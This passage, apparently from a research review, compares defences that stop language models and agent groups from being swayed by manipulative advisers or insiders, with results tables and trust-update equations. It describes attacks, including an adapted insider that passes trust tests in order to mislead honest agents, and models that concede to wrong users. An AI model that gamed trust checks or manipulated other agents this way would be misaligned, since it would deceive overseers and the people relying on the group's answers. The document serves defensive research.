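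Training on examples of failure doesn't help every model. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* reports an exploratory experiment in which such training raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness score to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%, even after training on their own failures. Other Llama models responded well to balanced training, so the low scores are more likely due to the training method or the particular models than to the Llama family. The score doesn't measure how models respond to corrections, so it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini learned to judge arguments or to reject them all.

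Developers can also try to make the persuader more honest, though Wei and colleagues found that this tends to make it somewhat less persuasive. A company that sells an AI adviser should accept that loss, but a fraudster wouldn't, so this approach protects people only from persuaders whose developers want to behave well.

### Instructions to demand evidence

Changing a model's instructions takes far fewer resources than retraining it. Basta and colleagues tested an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. Under this instruction, the model should recheck its answer when a user makes an unsupported claim, but change it only if an argument or fact survives that check. If the user gives no reason, the model should ask for one.

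The instruction made a large difference to Llama 3.3 70B. When users claimed authority, its concessions to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its concessions to right ones also fell, from 99% to 38%. The accuracy formula shows what this trade-off means in practice. If a model starts with 80% accuracy and a user challenges every answer, the instruction raises its final accuracy from 22% to

$$0.8 \times 0.89 + 0.2 \times 0.38 = 0.788$$

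or about 79%. This is a great improvement, but a model that ignored every user would finish with 80%.

Of the three models tested, only Llama improved in sensitivity. Even for Llama, the instruction's advantage over a simple warning against agreeing with the user was clear only when the user cited a source. Part of the improvement may be a measurement artefact, because Llama had previously conceded so often that its sensitivity could not be estimated reliably. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to concede, but its sensitivity did not improve, and it fell when users simply disagreed. The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, conceded about as often as before.

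The test put this instruction at a disadvantage because the scripted users never gave reasons, even when asked. A model following the instruction could recheck its own work but had no evidence from the user to evaluate. In real conversations, honest experts could explain their corrections, and the instruction might then block fewer of them. A skilled persuader could also argue plausibly for a wrong answer, and the test doesn't show how the instruction would perform against that.

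### Keeping the adviser's words away from the decision

Agents had often ignored their own ratings of advice, so Robinson and colleagues designed their vigilance harness to make agents act on those ratings. The harness splits each decision into three separate queries to the model so that the adviser's wording can't affect all of them.

One query extracts the recommended action from the advice. A second estimates the value of that action, *v*, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), without the advice itself in the prompt. A third chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

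The harness also keeps a running estimate of how far to trust the adviser, λ, which lies between 0 and 1. It treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the probability that a benevolent adviser would recommend such an action, and (1 − *v*)/2 as the corresponding probability for a malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the adviser is benevolent:

$$P = \frac{(1+v)\lambda}{(1+v)\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}$$

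Trust moves part of the way towards this probability:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(P - \lambda)$$

The constant α sets the learning rate. Recommendations with a value near zero barely affect trust because they provide little information about the adviser.

Suppose trust starts at 0.5, α is 0.5, and the model rates the recommended action at −0.6. The two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so *P* is 0.2. The new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5), or 0.41. If the model would choose a different action, the harness compares this trust with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. If τ is 0.7, the agent ignores the adviser.

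With a malicious adviser, the harness raised success by 36.4 percentage points on average, and a prompt warning the agent that advice might be manipulative raised it by 18.1. The difference between the two was largest in the coding tasks, where the harness added 22.5 points and the prompt less than one. But with a benevolent adviser, success fell by 17.2 points with the harness and 15.6 with the prompt.

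Combining these changes with the earlier averages gives the following success rates.

| Protection | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness prevented most of the damage from bad advice, but it kept less than three of the 20 points that good advice had added. On these averages, it beats both simpler policies only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are benevolent. Below that range, ignoring all advice does better, and above it, having no protection does better.

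The equations help explain why the agents ignored so much good advice. If trust starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5, one favourable recommendation raises trust to 0.5 + 0.25*v*². For trust to exceed a τ of 0.7, the model would have to rate the recommendation at about 0.9 or higher, but its ratings of benevolent recommendations averaged 0.54. The shopping and coding tasks each involved a single decision, so if trust started afresh with each task, an honest adviser had little chance of raising it above τ.

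The harness could be more useful when an agent deals with the same adviser for longer. Three recommendations in a row with a value of 0.6 would raise trust to about 0.73, enough for the agent to start following the adviser. A lower τ would also let through more good advice, but more bad advice too. Robinson and colleagues argue that caution was reasonable in their tasks because the models already did well alone, so bad advice could hurt their results more than good advice could help.

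The main strength of the design is that a malicious adviser's eloquence can't directly influence the value estimate. But the estimate still depends on how the options themselves look, so an adviser who recommends a convincing scam could get a high rating without making a persuasive argument for it. The researchers did not let advisers adapt to the harness, so its resistance to this strategy is unknown.

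### Weighting agents by their record

Abedini and colleagues used groups with an insider to test their proposal to weight agents by their record. The system's owner measured each agent's own accuracy by having it answer questions with known answers before it read the others' messages. The owner then attached a trust score to each agent's messages and told the other agents to follow the answer whose supporters had the highest combined trust, instead of the majority answer.

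In one version, the owner set the scores once, after ten initial questions. Each score was the square of the agent's accuracy, so an agent that was right 80% of the time scored 0.64. Another version had no initial test but updated the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. A third combined the initial test with these spot checks.

The researchers measured how often the insider got honest agents to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They also tested an insider that knew about the initial test and answered it correctly to gain trust.

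| Model | No defence | Initial test, ordinary insider | Initial test, adapted insider | Initial test and spot checks, adapted insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The initial test worked well until the insider adapted to it. The test then did far more harm than good, because the other agents had instructions to follow whoever had the highest score. Spot checks undid much of the harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Abedini and colleagues describe this insider as a worst case, since a real one might not know which questions belong to the test.

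Weighting agents by their records can in principle pass the two-sided test, because reliable agents gain influence as unreliable ones lose it. However, the researchers' measure covers only the harmful direction and doesn't show whether agents with high scores corrected the others' mistakes more often. The method also needs a steady supply of questions that have known answers and resemble the group's real work.

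### Filtering out faulty members

Engineers have long designed distributed computer systems to keep working when some of their parts fail or send false information. They call this Byzantine resilience, after a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. Ju and colleagues adapted three defences of this kind to debates among language models. Before an agent answers, each defence hides some of the other agents' messages from it.

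| Defence | Messages it hides | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25% |
| W-MSR | The dissenting answer with the least support | 46% |
| CP-WBFT | Answers from agents less confident than the reader | 32% |
| SAC | An answer that a separate model rates below the reader's own | 37% |

None of the defences restored the agents' original accuracy. They look for messages that seem abnormal, but the insider had learned to write ones that seemed normal and well argued. The confidence filter gave the least protection of the three, even though it used the probabilities with which each agent's model generated its answer, which are harder to fake than a stated level of confidence.

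W-MSR worked best, but it hides any isolated answer, right or wrong. It therefore hides a correction from an agent that is alone in noticing the group's mistake, but not an insider's answer that one honest agent has already accepted. The three defences hardly affected accuracy when there was no attack, so the lost corrections may have been rare or unimportant in these debates. They would matter more in a group whose members often made the same mistake.

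The results were more mixed in the game where agents try to meet at one point. The confidence filter raised the success rate without an attack from 46% to 72%, but the rate with the insider stayed at 14%. SAC lowered the success rate to 25% even when every agent was honest.

### How the remedies compare

The experiments used different models, persuaders and tasks, so the remedies can't be ranked by the size of their gains. The table shows what a developer would need for each remedy and what is known about its drawbacks.

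| Remedy | What it needs | Main gain | Main cost | Tested against a persuader adapted to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-balanced training | Access to the model's parameters, and questions with known answers | Llama-3.1-70B kept 80% of its right answers, up from 55%, and corrected more errors | Mistral-7B corrected somewhat fewer errors | No |
| Holistic DPO | The same, and a model to write ideal replies | Llama-3.1-8B gave up 14% of its right safety answers, down from 94% | It accepted 89% of corrections on knowledge, down from 99% | No |
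| Adversarial training | Access to the model's parameters, a trained insider, and debates with and without it | Accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 69% | The effect on accepting corrections is unknown | No |
| Evidence-gated instruction | Control of the model's instructions | Llama 3.3 70B conceded to 11% of wrong users who claimed authority, down from 97% | It conceded to 38% of right ones, down from 99% | No |
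| Vigilance harness | Three queries per decision, and an estimate of the model's ability | Success with malicious advice rose by 36.4 points | Success with good advice fell by 17.2 points | No |
| Trust-adaptive weighting | A central owner, and regular questions with known answers | The initial test reduced successful attacks for all five models | Agents may follow an insider with a good record | Yes, and even with spot checks three of five models did worse than with no defence |
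| Byzantine-resilience defences | Control of which messages agents see | Accuracy under attack rose from 25% to between 32% and 46% | They can hide a lone correct agent | No |

Balanced training of the two Llama models comes closest to passing the two-sided test, since both became harder to mislead and slightly easier to correct. Only those who can retrain the model can use this method, which excludes most companies that rent one from a developer. Those companies can use instructions, a harness or filters, but all of these risk losing good advice along with bad.

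The last column is the most worrying because attackers will look for ways around a defence, and the one remedy that faced an adapted persuader performed much worse as a result. Balanced and adversarial training might resist adapted attackers better, because they change the target's judgement and don't rely on a score that an attacker can inflate, but nobody has shown this. Ju and colleagues could test it by retraining their insider against the agents they have made more robust.
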